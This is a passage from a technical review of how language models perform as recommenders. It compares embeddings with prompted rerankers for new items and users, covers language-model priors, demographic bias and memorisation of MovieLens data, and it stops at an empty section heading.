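Scores fall as the questions depend more on behaviour, but the rows aren't pure tests. A model can often guess the next brand by repeating one from the history, so the top row mixes facts with preferences. Because the wrong options were random, a model can sometimes find the product with similar buyers just by choosing the same type of product. On a set of 396 Netflix films, the best score for similar viewers was only 21%. The bottom row uses another recommender's vectors as the right answer, so a low score there shows disagreement with that recommender, not necessarily a bad recommendation.

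A language model's familiarity with an item only weakly predicts how well the model recommends it. In *Filling the Gaps*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how familiar Qwen2.5 7B was with each beauty product on Amazon in several ways, including the probability of the product's title and the consistency of the model's descriptions when asked several times. All the measures correlated weakly with how often the model ranked the right product first. The product's popularity in the shop's own data was a better predictor than any of them.

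Their alternative is a small recommendation test for each item. The prompt contains part of a real user's history, the item that came next and a few wrong options, some of them similar to the right one. The item's score is the probability that the model picks it, averaged over several histories. This score tracks accuracy much better, as expected, because it measures nearly the same task. But it requires past interactions with the item, so a shop can't compute it for a new product.

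Differences between models are harder to explain. *Can LLMs Outshine Conventional Recommenders?* (2025) found that most language models performed close to random when recommending without examples, while Mistral, GLM and Qwen-2 did clearly better. The paper attributes this to recommendation signals in those models' pretraining data. That is plausible, but larger Qwen-2 models also did better than smaller ones, so general ability could explain part of the gap. On MovieLens, a model may also have memorised the test records, a risk discussed in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026).

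### Removing the titles, or everything else

He et al. tested which parts of a film request the models use by changing the conversations in three ways. One version kept only the film titles. Another removed the titles and kept the rest, such as "something slow and sad, set in space". The third replaced each title with a random one.

Keeping only the titles lowered Recall@5 by more than 60% on average. Removing or replacing them cost the GPT models less than 10%. These are the Recall@5 scores for GPT-4 and for a collaborative filtering model trained on each dataset:

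| Method and input | INSPIRED | ReDIAL | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, titles removed | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4, titles only | 0.052 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Collaborative filtering, titles only | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.018 |

INSPIRED and ReDIAL contain conversations between paid workers, while the Reddit dataset contains real requests. When the input contained only titles, the trained model beat GPT-4 on INSPIRED and ReDIAL, so GPT-4's associations were a weak substitute for a collaborative signal. GPT-4 beat the trained model on Reddit, where 12,982 films appeared as answers no more than three times each. With so little for the trained model to learn from, GPT-4's associations were more useful than the collaborative signal.

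He and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the descriptive text, but a later test weakens this conclusion considerably. Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Retrieval for Large Language Model-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, found that the program used to locate film titles in the Reddit data was inaccurate. Any title it missed would have stayed in the "removed" version. When they located the titles with GPT-4o and repeated the random replacement, Recall@5 fell by about 0.05, compared with less than 0.01 in the original test. This fall may overstate what the real titles contributed, because random titles can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. Still, titles clearly matter more than the 2023 result suggested.

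Neither experiment's results transfer directly to a shop. A Reddit user explains what they want, while a purchase history lists only items. When both kinds of information are available, they may overlap. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) compared tastes stated in words with lists of liked items and found little benefit in giving a model both.

Zhu and colleagues also tried adding information to the prompt. Plots and other film data made the recommendations worse, partly because the search for them was crude. When a request for films like *City of God* mentioned Brazil, for example, the search returned films with "Brazil" in the title. Adding films that other users had mentioned together with the requester's favourites helped, once GPT-4o had discarded the irrelevant ones and reranked its final list. The model could therefore use a collaborative signal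 that its pretraining had not fully supplied.

### A simple map from text to preferences

A model's embeddings may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers to prompts. In *Language Representations Can be What Recommenders Need*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for preference information in embeddings with one of the simplest tools available.

They turned each item's title into an embedding z and represented each user by the average embedding of that user's past items. They then trained a single matrix W, which multiplies both:

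item vector = W z_item  user vector = W z_user

The score is the cosine between the two vectors. Training adjusts W to bring users closer to the items they chose than to randomly sampled ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. These are Recall@20 scores on two Amazon datasets. LightGCN is a strong collaborative filtering model that learns a separate vector for every user and item:

| Method | Video games | Books |
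|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0323 | 0.0437 |
| LightGCN | 0.1007 | 0.0723 |
| BERT embeddings with a trained map | 0.0524 | 0.0226 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, no map | 0.0879 | 0.0434 |
| text-embedding-3-large with a trained map | 0.1367 | 0.0735 |

With the map, text embeddings of titles matched LightGCN on books and beat it on games. The map can't store a separate position for each book, because every book goes through the same W. It can only strengthen or weaken existing differences between embeddings, so two titles with identical embeddings would stay identical. The embeddings must therefore already contain at least some of the information that separates one group of readers from another.

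Some of the information that pretraining supplies goes beyond similar wording. Films with gay themes were scattered in the original embeddings because their titles and subjects have little else in common, but the map placed them close together. Larger Llama 2 models also gave better results than smaller ones.

These recommendations depended on the map as well as the language model. The map learned from thousands of users which differences matter, and without it Recall@20 on books was 0.0434, about the same as plain matrix factorisation. Sheng and colleagues say that collaborative signals "may be implicitly encoded" in language models. Their caution is justified because a map could also learn from interactions that certain ordinary facts, such as author or subject, predict what people buy. BERT's poor scores show that the quality of the embeddings matters, but a network with random weights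 would be a stricter control because it has had no pretraining.

Item cold start becomes easier either way. A new book gets a vector as soon as it has a title, and the map applies to it as to any other book. The service still needs interactions with other books to train the map.

### When extra text helps

Giving the model more text about each item has had mixed results. Lee and colleagues compared prompts that had only titles with prompts that added every item's attributes. In their main comparison, the attributes lowered accuracy on three of four datasets. They also tested the larger Qwen2.5 32B on MovieLens with one correct candidate and 19 random ones, so a random pick would be right 5% of the time. Adding genres cut the share of correct first choices from 18.1% to 12.9%.

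They got better results by adding text only for items the model handled badly in the small recommendation test, especially items that were popular or recent in the user's history. For example, for the game *Salt and Sanctuary*, the prompt would add a short description and name two related games the model handles well, *Blasphemous* and *Dead Cells*. The method raised the share to 20.1% on MovieLens, and from 29.5% to 40.7% on beauty products. Much of this help is unavailable for a new item, because the method uses interaction records to choose both which items to describe and which related items to name.

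Customer reviews record tastes as well as facts, but they do not always help a language model predict ratings. *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon data to test how well small Llama and Qwen models predict the star rating a user would give an item. Removing all the reviews and keeping only past ratings generally improved predictions when the models had neither worked examples nor fine-tuning. It made predictions slightly worse when the prompt included worked examples, and made little difference after fine-tuning.

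The reviews did affect the models' predictions. When Tan and colleagues shuffled reviews between products, Llama 3B's average error on computer games rose from 0.84 to 1.02 stars. The more likely problem is that reviews are an imperfect guide to ratings, because some buyers complain at length and still give five stars. In *Learning to Shop Like Humans*, Wei (2025) reports the opposite result for reranking, where selecting the reviews relevant to the current choice improved the rankings on four Amazon datasets. The two studies don't really conflict, because they differ in both the task and how reviews were selected, but including every available review in the prompt is still hard to justify.

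Product descriptions also contain advertising. *Beyond Utility* describes one case where matching words in the titles helped a language model find an unpopular item that conventional recommenders missed. In another case, the model tended to put an item at the top of the list, whatever the user wanted, because its long title advertised "natural ingredients", "large capacity" and other selling points. A seller could exploit this weakness, and a new item has no sales record to check its description against.

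### Items newer than the training text

Many item cold-start tests simulate new items by deleting existing ones from the data. *ItemRAG* (2025), which adds co-purchase records to the prompt, removed the correct items and all their interactions from both the training data and the records the system could search. Accuracy fell by only 1% on average. This is encouraging for a shop that starts to stock an established product, but less so for a newly released product, because the deleted items may still appear in the language model's pretraining data.

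Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing real novelty. They divided film requests by whether any of the correct films came out after a given year, such as 2020. Recommendations were less accurate for the group with recent films. The knowledge cutoff can't explain the gap, because GPT-4o's training text extended past the release of every film in the dataset. More likely, people had written less about the recent films. The requests may also have been harder. Adding films that other users had mentioned improved recommendations more for the recent group, as one would expect if the model had learned weaker associations for recent films.

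About 15% of the films came out after the older GPT-4's training text ended. It had no facts or associations for those films, so it could recommend them only by matching, and only if the prompt listed them. A clean test would compare how well one model recommends items from before and after its cutoff, using items of similar popularity and the same kind of description for each. Deletion tests and splits by release year can't measure that difference.

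### Pretraining as a first guess

All this suggests treating a language model's knowledge as a prior, meaning an estimate made before the data arrive and revised afterwards. *Language-Model Prior Overcomes Cold-Start Items* (2024) builds the idea into a recommender's training. It adds a penalty that keeps items close together if a language model judges them similar:

ρ Σ s_ik ‖q_i − q_k‖²

Here s_ik is the similarity of items i and k (from 0 to 1), the q's are the items' vectors, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

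In the invented toy shop, this supplies the information about the marble run's vector that the ratings lacked. Suppose a language model scores the marble run's similarity as 0.8 to the jigsaw, 0.2 to the kite and 0 to the other toys. If the other vectors stay fixed, the penalty is smallest when the marble run's vector is the weighted average of the jigsaw's (1.5, 0.5) and the kite's (0.5, 1.5), which is (1.3, 0.7). The predicted ratings are then 3.6 for Ana and 2.4 for Ben. Once customers rate the marble run, their ratings move its vector away from this starting point if the guess was wrong.

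How quickly should that happen? The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose 20% of customers who see the marble run like it, but the shop doesn't know this. A language model guesses the share, and the shop treats the guess as worth m = 10 observations. After n customers have seen the toy, the estimate is

(m × guess + number who liked it) / (m + n)

The table shows what happens with a fairly good guess of 30% and a bad one of 60%:

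| Customers shown the toy | Number who liked it | Data alone | Weight of the guess | Estimate from 30% | Estimate from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 100% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 91% | 27% | 55% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 67% | 27% | 47% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 17% | 22% | 27% |

The data and the guess have equal weight after ten customers. After 50, even the bad guess adds only limited error. The data column matches the true rate after five customers only because exactly one of them happened to like the toy. A sample of five is typically off by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a sample of 50.

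The right value of m depends on how good the guess is. If the true share is t and the guess is g, the value that minimises the expected squared error is

m = t(1 − t) / (g − t)²

This gives 0.16/0.01 = 16 observations for the guess of 30% and 0.16/0.16 = 1 for the guess of 60%. A shop can't know t for a new toy, but it can set m by checking how far the model's guesses missed on earlier launches. The right m might be large for guesses about famous films and small for guesses about obscure toys.

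*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type at Naver Webtoon, a South Korean comics service that shows readers' comments to attract people to a comic. GPT-4.1 reads each new comment and estimates how often people will click on it, and the system gives that estimate as much weight as click data from 40 showings. The median comment was shown only 12 times in a week, so the estimate still had about 77% of the weight (40/52) after that week. The developers chose 40 to make the effect visible, not because it was the best value. In a live test, the estimates helped most when feedback was sparse, with the largest gains after a little feedback had accumulated.

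In Tan and colleagues' rating test, language models with no task-specific training generally beat the trained deep-learning baselines for users with one to five past interactions, and generally lost to them for users with six to ten. This crossover is only a rough guide, and it depends on the measure of error. On musical instruments, Llama 3B had a smaller average error than RGCL, one of the baselines (0.56 stars against 0.64), but a larger squared error (1.09 against 0.77), so it must have made more large mistakes.

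A prompted language model has no explicit parameter m to set how much its pretraining counts relative to a user's history. Adding more history to the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will have more influence, and in tests by Hou and colleagues, going from 5 past items to 50 made GPT-3.5's rankings worse. To make interaction data count for more as they accumulate, a service has to adjust the balance outside the prompt, for instance by combining the model's score with a trained recommender's and gradually giving the recommender more weight.

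## How well do untrained language models serve new users?

A new service has no interaction data. It has descriptions of its items and perhaps a few facts about each user, such as an occupation or one favourite film. It can give this information to a language model in a prompt and ask for a ranking, or it can use a text embedding model to compare the user's information with the item descriptions. Before 2025, researchers had mostly studied prompting. That year, Kusano and colleagues tested both methods on new users under the same conditions, and the embedding models performed better in almost every case.

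### What a profile is worth

Kusano and colleagues sampled 500 users from each dataset and set aside each user's three latest items. Each user's candidate set held those three items and 47 random ones. The rerankers were OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini and Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B. Neither the rerankers nor the embedding models were trained on the services' data.

In some of the tests, the models had only a profile to work from. A MovieLens profile consists of age, gender and occupation. Profiles from a job site add such details as a degree and its subject, and some also list past jobs. These are the Recall@10 scores:

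| Method | Films: age, gender, occupation | Jobs: no work history | Jobs: with work history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| BM25 | 0.202 | 0.321 | 0.423 | 0.315 |
| gte-modernbert-base (embedding) | 0.221 | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.247 | 0.408 | 0.521 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3-8B (reranker) | 0.187 | 0.061 | 0.092 | 0.114 |
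| gpt-4.1-mini (reranker) | 0.218 | 0.273 | 0.355 | 0.282 |
| gpt-4.1 (reranker) | 0.269 | 0.283 | 0.381 | 0.311 |

On average, gpt-4.1 did no better than BM25, a keyword-matching method. Of the three true items, each method placed an average of about 0.9 in the top ten, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed 1.2.

The kind of profile matters at least as much as the method. A list of past jobs nearly describes the next one, so even BM25 reaches 0.423 by matching words like "customer service". Age, gender and occupation are very weak predictors of which films someone will watch, so every method stays near chance.

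Films are also the only domain where gpt-4.1 came out ahead, but this is weak evidence that it inferred users' tastes from their profiles. Because the candidates were random, a model could beat chance by favouring famous titles and ignoring the profile, and the comparison has no popularity baseline to detect this. gpt-4.1 may also have memorised parts of MovieLens.

### What one past item adds

The other tests replaced the profile with items from the user's past. An embedding model then scores a candidate by its average similarity to the m past items:

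score(i) = (1/m) Σⱼ cos(f(tⱼ), f(tᵢ))

Here f(t) is the vector for text t, and j runs over the past items. With a single past item, Recall@10 was as follows:

| Method | MovieLens | Jobs | Amazon music | Amazon films | Amazon books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.388 | 0.414 | 0.345 | 0.367 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct (embedding) | 0.465 | 0.511 | 0.535 | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.536 |
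| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.535 | 0.509 | 0.587 | 0.514 |
| gpt-4.1-mini (reranker) | 0.339 | 0.272 | 0.405 | 0.323 | 0.487 | 0.365 |
| gpt-4.1 (reranker) | 0.391 | 0.363 | 0.453 | 0.399 | 0.556 | 0.433 |

The two tables average over different datasets, so Qwen3-Embedding-8B's rise from 0.392 to 0.514 doesn't measure the benefit of knowing one past choice. In a fairer comparison, on MovieLens alone, knowing one film a user had chosen raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score from 0.247 to 0.465 and gpt-4.1's from 0.269 to 0.391. For jobs, a profile with a work history (0.521) was at least as useful to Qwen3-Embedding-8B as one past choice (0.475).

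When Kusano and colleagues lengthened the history to three, five and ten items, every method improved. With ten items, gpt-4.1 had overtaken three older or smaller embedding models on recall, but it was still significantly behind Qwen3-Embedding-8B and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. There was also no large group of users whom the reranker served better. Except with film profiles, gpt-4.1 beat Qwen3-Embedding-8B for fewer than a quarter of users in every dataset.

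### Why did the rerankers do badly?

The length of the candidate list explains at most part of the gap between gpt-4.1 and the Qwen embedding models. Kusano and colleagues cut the candidates from 50 to 10 and measured Recall@5. With only a profile, gpt-4.1 was now about level with the embedding models, but with one or more past items, the embedding models still led.

Another explanation is that language models identify suitable items but rank them poorly. Kusano and colleagues favour this explanation because gpt-4.1 scored below BM25 on NDCG@10 even where its recall was higher. But their NDCG scores are hard to interpret. Under the usual formula, a random ordering of 50 items, three of them true, should score about 0.13. BM25 scored 0.235 on film profiles with recall at chance level, which would require nearly all its correct films to be in the top two or three places. The researchers more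 likely normalised the metric differently, so recall is the safer measure here.

Some of the failures probably come from broken output, such as repeated numbers, too few numbers or numbers not on the list, rather than from misjudging taste. Qwen3-8B scored 0.061 on jobs, while picking any ten valid candidate numbers at random would score 0.20. A model that only misjudged people's taste would score near chance. Job descriptions often exceed 500 tokens, so a prompt with 50 of them can run to more than 25,000 tokens. On films, where many texts have only about ten tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 0.187.

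If Qwen3-8B often failed to return a usable list when reranking, the gap between 0.114 and 0.392 mostly measures how well a small model handles a long prompt. It would then be weak evidence about reranking versus embedding, even though Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B belong to the same family and are the same size.

Language models also contributed to the winning method. Alibaba trained the Qwen embedding models on pairs of queries and documents that its language models had written. The embedding model gte-modernbert-base, trained without such pairs, did barely better than chance on jobs and worse than BM25. The advantage therefore applies to recent embedding models built with the help of language models, not to text embeddings in general.

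Kusano and colleagues tested whether a language model could improve recommendations by rewriting the user's profile before the embedding step. They had gpt-4.1 turn each profile into ten search queries, such as "entry level economics jobs". When only a profile was available, this improved gte-modernbert-base by nearly 50%, but most other models gained less than 5%, and no model using the queries matched Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the original text. With one or three past items, the rewriting nearly always lowered the scores. The original text seems to give a good embedding model enough information, and the ten queries add guesses that may be wrong.

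### From music to films and back

A new service may know its users from elsewhere. A shop that has sold someone music, for example, might start selling films. Kusano and colleagues simulated this with Amazon customers who had bought in two domains, using one item from the first domain to rank 50 candidates from the second:

| Known purchase → candidates | BM25 | gpt-4.1 | gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
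| Music → films | 0.249 | 0.265 | 0.416 |
| Films → music | 0.175 | 0.209 | 0.332 |
| Books → films | 0.238 | 0.302 | 0.409 |
| Films → books | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.321 |
| Average Recall@10 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.369 |

Recommendations are much worse when a user's past item comes from a different domain. When recommending films, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct reached a recall of 0.560 from one past film but only 0.416 from one past album. The two tests had different users, so the size of the drop is approximate. One past film barely helped gpt-4.1 choose books or music.

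Even the embedding model's success may partly reflect easy matches. Someone who buys a band's albums may also buy its concert film, and a novel's readers may buy the film adaptation. An embedding model can match these items by their shared names without having learned how taste in music relates to taste in films.

### What a fairer contest would need

The experiment used only one prompt. gpt-4.1 might have done better by scoring the candidates one at a time, which worked better for Qwen2.5 7B when Lyu and Xia had it rank 200 films. The result therefore suggests only that one cheap and common way of using a language model performs worse than embeddings.

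The random candidates are a more serious problem. Suppose a customer has bought one jazz album. A random set of 47 albums may include only one or two jazz albums, so a method that recognises the genre will do well, and text embeddings are very good at that. In a real shop, an earlier step would have removed most of the rock and opera, and the reranker would have to choose among 50 jazz albums. Topical similarity would then be much less useful for predicting which one the customer wants.

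*Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) warns that sampling negatives and adding true items to the candidate set by hand can make language-model rerankers look better than they are. Kusano and colleagues did both, and their rerankers still performed poorly. However, these practices also inflate the results of embedding models, perhaps by more. Lyu and Xia avoided this problem by using harder candidates, but they did not test text embedding models or new users. It is therefore still unknown whether embeddings or a current reranker would do better on hard candidates for new users.

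The result also applies only to services without usable training data. An established shop can train SASRec on other customers' records and use it to recommend items to a newcomer with a few purchases. In the toy data described earlier, SASRec scored about fifty times chance for such users. A text embedding model that beats gpt-4.1 does not necessarily beat SASRec.

### Which embedding model?

Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Specialization?*, compared general text embedding models, which had no recommendation training, with models fine-tuned for particular tasks or domains. The general models did better in both sequential recommendation and product search. Attimonelli et al. attribute this to the general models spreading information more evenly across the dimensions of their vectors. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, different products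 end up with similar vectors. Keeping only the most informative directions improved the specialised models, which fits that explanation.

This supports the use of general embedding models, but it isn't a test on new users.

*EncodeRec* (2026) reasonably objects to relying on general models because their developers train them on broad web text, without optimising for details that matter in a shop, such as fine-grained product attributes and specialist terms. A general model might represent a trail running shoe and a track running shoe as similar because both texts are about running shoes.

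The two positions are compatible if general models vary a lot in how well they suit recommendation, and there is evidence that they do. *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 leading models on sequential recommendation, collaborative filtering and product search. This ranking correlated only weakly with the one on MTEB, the standard benchmark for text embeddings. In the tables above, for example, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct slightly beats the newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is better at retrieving documents. A service that picks the top model from a general leaderboard may therefore choose badly, and a new service has no interactions of its own to test the choice on.

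### Asking people what they like

The best case for prompted language models is that new users can write two sentences about the films they enjoy, even though they have no purchase history. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* tested the use of such descriptions in 2023 with 153 paid raters. Each wrote a short description of the films they liked and another of those they disliked, then named five films of each kind. Later they rated 40 films from one to five, including films they hadn't seen, which they judged from a picture and a plot summary.

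Twenty of the 40 films were random picks, half from the 1,000 films with the most ratings and half from the next 4,000. The other 20 were personalized recommendations, ten from a collaborative filtering model and ten from a keyword search of reviews. The raters scored every candidate, which avoided a flaw in most tests on past data, where a good recommendation can count as wrong merely because the person had never come across it.

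The language model was a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters. It scored each title by its probability after the user's description or list of films. In the version with examples, the prompt also included three other raters' descriptions and favourite films. These are the NDCG@10 scores, which give more credit for films with higher ratings:

| Method | What it knew about the user | 20 random films | Films the user hadn't seen |
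|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Nothing | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Most popular | Nothing | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Keyword search of reviews | Description | 0.623 | 0.542 |
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Five liked films | 0.644 | 0.573 |
| SLIM, another collaborative filter | Five liked films | 0.617 | 0.577 |
| PaLM, no examples | Five liked films | 0.631 | 0.571 |
| PaLM, no examples | Description | 0.626 | 0.563 |
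| PaLM, three examples | Description | 0.650 | 0.571 |

PaLM performed about as well as models trained on large numbers of ratings, despite having no such training. The table doesn't show that it was better. The margins of error are about 0.03 for the random films and 0.04 for the unseen ones, so most of the methods overlap, including the popularity list. On the random films, keyword search did as well as PaLM without examples, which agrees with the later comparison between BM25 and gpt-4.1. The advantage of using descriptions might be different against a modern embedding model, which was not available in 2023.

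For a film service, ratings of unseen films are the better test of a recommendation method. The raters gave films they had already seen an average of 4.29 and unseen films 3.00, so a method can get high ratings by recommending films people already know. Of the ten films the collaborative filter picked for each rater, 46% were already familiar, compared with 22% of the random popular films.

Raters also took less time to describe the films they liked (a median of 67 seconds) than to name five of them (174 seconds). Descriptions written after listing favourites took 152 seconds and gave no better results. Adding dislikes made no meaningful difference, and dislikes alone did no better than the popularity list. A service using a language model for newcomers could therefore ask only one open question about what they like.

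### Newer models answering real requests

Requests on Reddit provide a larger test of the same idea with a recent model, which knows nothing about the person except the request and perhaps a few earlier replies. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, had GPT-5.6 write 20 titles for each request, with no candidate set and no examples. Recall@20 is the share of one responder's suggestions that appeared among the 20:

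| Method | Films (7,404 in catalogue) | Books (74,474) | Musicians (38,881) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.159 | 0.216 | 0.092 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.226 | 0.237 | 0.074 |

GPT-5.6 was far ahead on films and slightly ahead on books, but on music it did worse than even a list of the most popular artists. The absolute scores understate its quality because responders name only about two items each and leave out many good answers. This affects all three methods, so it can't explain the result for music.

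The good results also call for some caution. Li and colleagues warn that models may have memorised Reddit threads, and the book requests in their test date from 2017. GPT-5.6 also extracted the book titles and artist names that count as correct answers, which might slightly favour its own suggestions. A smaller model, a two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 trained on earlier requests, matched GPT-5.6 on films and clearly beat it on books and music.

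Recent papers don't always test recent models. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026), which includes users with only a few interactions, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Reddit test used a current model but didn't compare it with an embedding baseline, whereas the 2025 comparison included that baseline but used older rerankers. Testing a current model against the embedding baseline would take little work and would show whether stronger models have closed the gap.

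### When age and gender are all the model has

A model given only a user's demographics has to rely on what it has learned about groups. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) measured how much such details change the recommendations in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*. They gave small open models a list of 500 films, songs or universities and asked for the best 20 for a user. One prompt had no personal details, and each of the others added a single attribute, such as "a girl", a nationality, a religion or a parent's occupation. They averaged the results over five runs.

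One of their measures compares the list A for a user with the attribute and the list N for the neutral user:

divergence = 1 − |A ∩ N| / |A ∪ N|

Identical lists score 0 and lists with no item in common score 1. Two lists of 20 that share 12 items contain 28 different items between them, so they score 1 − 12/28 = 0.57. Google's Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.55 for both films and universities, and 0.27 for songs. A single attribute therefore changed roughly eight of the 20 films or universities, but only about three of the songs. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, which would also make two neutral lists differ.

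The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. Action films made up 35.0% of the neutral user's list, compared with 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8%, or about three films in 20, for "a girl". The gap was smaller between "a male" (32.0%) and "a female" (18.0%). Random variation would not produce such a consistent drop for girls and women.

This could be a stereotype or a sensible guess. Girls may watch fewer action films on average, but the benchmark can't test this because it has no record of what real users enjoyed. Even if the average is accurate, ranking can exaggerate the difference. As a hypothetical example, if 55% of boys and 45% of girls prefer action films to comedies, a recommender that knows only gender and ranks the likelier choice first will put an action film first for every boy and a comedy first for every girl. A difference of ten percentage points in taste becomes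 a complete separation in recommendations, and 45% of each group get the wrong film first.

Changing the model size was not a simple fix. Gemma 3 12B reacted more strongly to personal attributes than the 4B model, perhaps because it follows instructions more closely. The 1B model often diverged because it couldn't do the task reliably. All three are small by current standards, so the results can't be extended to the largest models without a new test.

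Andre and colleagues also found a strong tilt towards Western films. They made up 91.3% of the 12B model's list for a neutral user, almost the same as for "a German" and close to the 94.0% for "an American". The share fell to 48.0% for "a Chinese" and 22.0% for "a Japanese", but it was 85.3% for "a Muslim" and 96.0% for "an African". The neutral figure is weaker evidence of a tilt because the 500 candidates came from the highest-rated films on IMDb, which are probably mostly Western, so a random choice would also have a high share. The figure for "an African" is harder to explain this way, because the attribute should have lowered the share.

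When the prompt also described the user as an "action movie fan", the 12B model's lists became more alike across many of the attributes, especially for "girl". Part of this is automatic, since every list now comes from the same smaller pool of action films. Stating the preference still helps a girl who likes action films, who would otherwise have received very few.

Demographic profiles can change a list of recommended films a great deal but do little to improve it. In the test by Kusano and colleagues, no method did much better than chance using age, gender and occupation together. Knowing one favourite film helped much more, and a service that asks for one can leave gender out of the prompt.

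## How far does memorised test data inflate the results?

Many of the results so far come from MovieLens-1M, which anyone can download. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) found that 17.2% of papers at RecSys 2024, a leading recommendation conference, and 22% at SIGIR 2024, a leading search conference, used the dataset. If a language model was trained on the ratings file and can recall it, the model may be able to name a user's last film even when the prompt leaves it out. A high score would then be poor evidence of how well the model would serve a new customer, whose choices were not in its training data.

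### What models can reproduce from MovieLens

The dataset consists of three files. One gives each film's ID, title and genres, another gives each user's ID, gender, age, occupation and zip code, and the third lists the ratings. Di Palma and colleagues define memorisation separately for each:

- **Item memorisation:** given a film's ID, the model produces the film's attributes.
- **User memorisation:** given a user's ID, the model produces the user's attributes.
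- **Interaction memorisation:** given a user's ID and some previous interactions, the model produces the next film's ID and its rating.

Coverage is the share of a file's records that a model reproduces. The test was slightly easier than the definitions, because a film counted if the model gave the right title, and an interaction counted if it gave the right film ID, regardless of the rating.

The prompt told the model to act as the dataset, showed it a few IDs with their correct records, and then gave it an ID to complete. The last column of the table comes from a separate recommendation test:

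| Model | Films | Users | Interactions | Hit rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.76% | 16.52% | 9.37% | 0.280 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.47% | 17.38% | 8.92% | 0.230 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.47% | 13.34% | 7.17% | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.09% | 15.30% | 8.32% | 0.198 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.01% | 15.81% | 6.83% | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.65% | 5.84% | 2.08% | 0.229 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71% | 13.59% | 3.82% | 0.069 |
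| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.68% | 13.26% | 6.22% | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.93% | 10.98% | 6.49% | 0.022 |

The film column is strong evidence that GPT-4o's training text included the film list. MovieLens numbers its films arbitrarily, so a model could not get 81% of them right by guessing. Both models reproduced more of the popular films. GPT-4o reproduced 89% of the most-rated fifth and 64% of the least-rated fifth. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 20% and 6%.

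The MovieLens-1M film list is short, and many programming tutorials reprint parts of it, while the ratings file has a million rows of numbers. Memorising that film 1 is *Toy Story* gives a model no information about who watched it.

### Do models that recall more recommend better?

Di Palma and colleagues tested recommendation by giving each model the dataset's name, a user's ID and the titles of 80% of the user's films, then asking for 50 more titles. They scored the answers against the 20% left out of the prompt. They observed that the models that had memorised more also recommended better than others in the same family, and they warn that memorisation may be driving the scores.

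Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit this pattern. It has lower coverage than Llama 3.1 70B in all three columns, but its hit rate is much higher, and higher even than the 405B model's.

A rough calculation from the table also weakens the inference. Across the nine models, the rank correlation with the hit rate is 0.77 for film coverage, 0.60 for user coverage and 0.45 for interaction coverage. If models were scoring well by recalling the hidden ratings, interaction coverage should have the strongest correlation, but it has the weakest. With only nine models, 0.45 could easily be chance. General ability could account for much of the remaining correlation, because larger models tend to remember more of their training text and do better at most tasks. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* still lists the relation between memorisation and recommendation quality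 as a question for further research.

Knowing the film list could also inflate a model's score, even if the model remembered no ratings. The prompt listed no candidates, so the models had to name films from a catalogue that ends in 2000. A model that knows this catalogue wastes fewer answers on films that can't count as correct. This would explain why film coverage has the strongest correlation. The advantage should mostly disappear when the prompt lists the candidates.

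The comparison with conventional recommenders doesn't help measure the inflation, because the baselines look too weak. GPT-4o's hit rate was 0.280, against 0.041 for the best trained baseline, a form of matrix factorisation, and 0.021 for the most-popular list. More than half of the users in MovieLens-1M rated its most-rated film, *American Beauty*. If the hidden films were a random fifth of each user's ratings, recommending each user the most-rated film missing from their visible history should succeed nearly one time in five. A split by date might explain part of the gap between that rate and 0.021. GPT-3.5 lost to both the most-popular list and matrix factorisation in the earlier test by Hou and colleagues, which used the same dataset but listed 20 candidates.

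### Do models remember who watched what?

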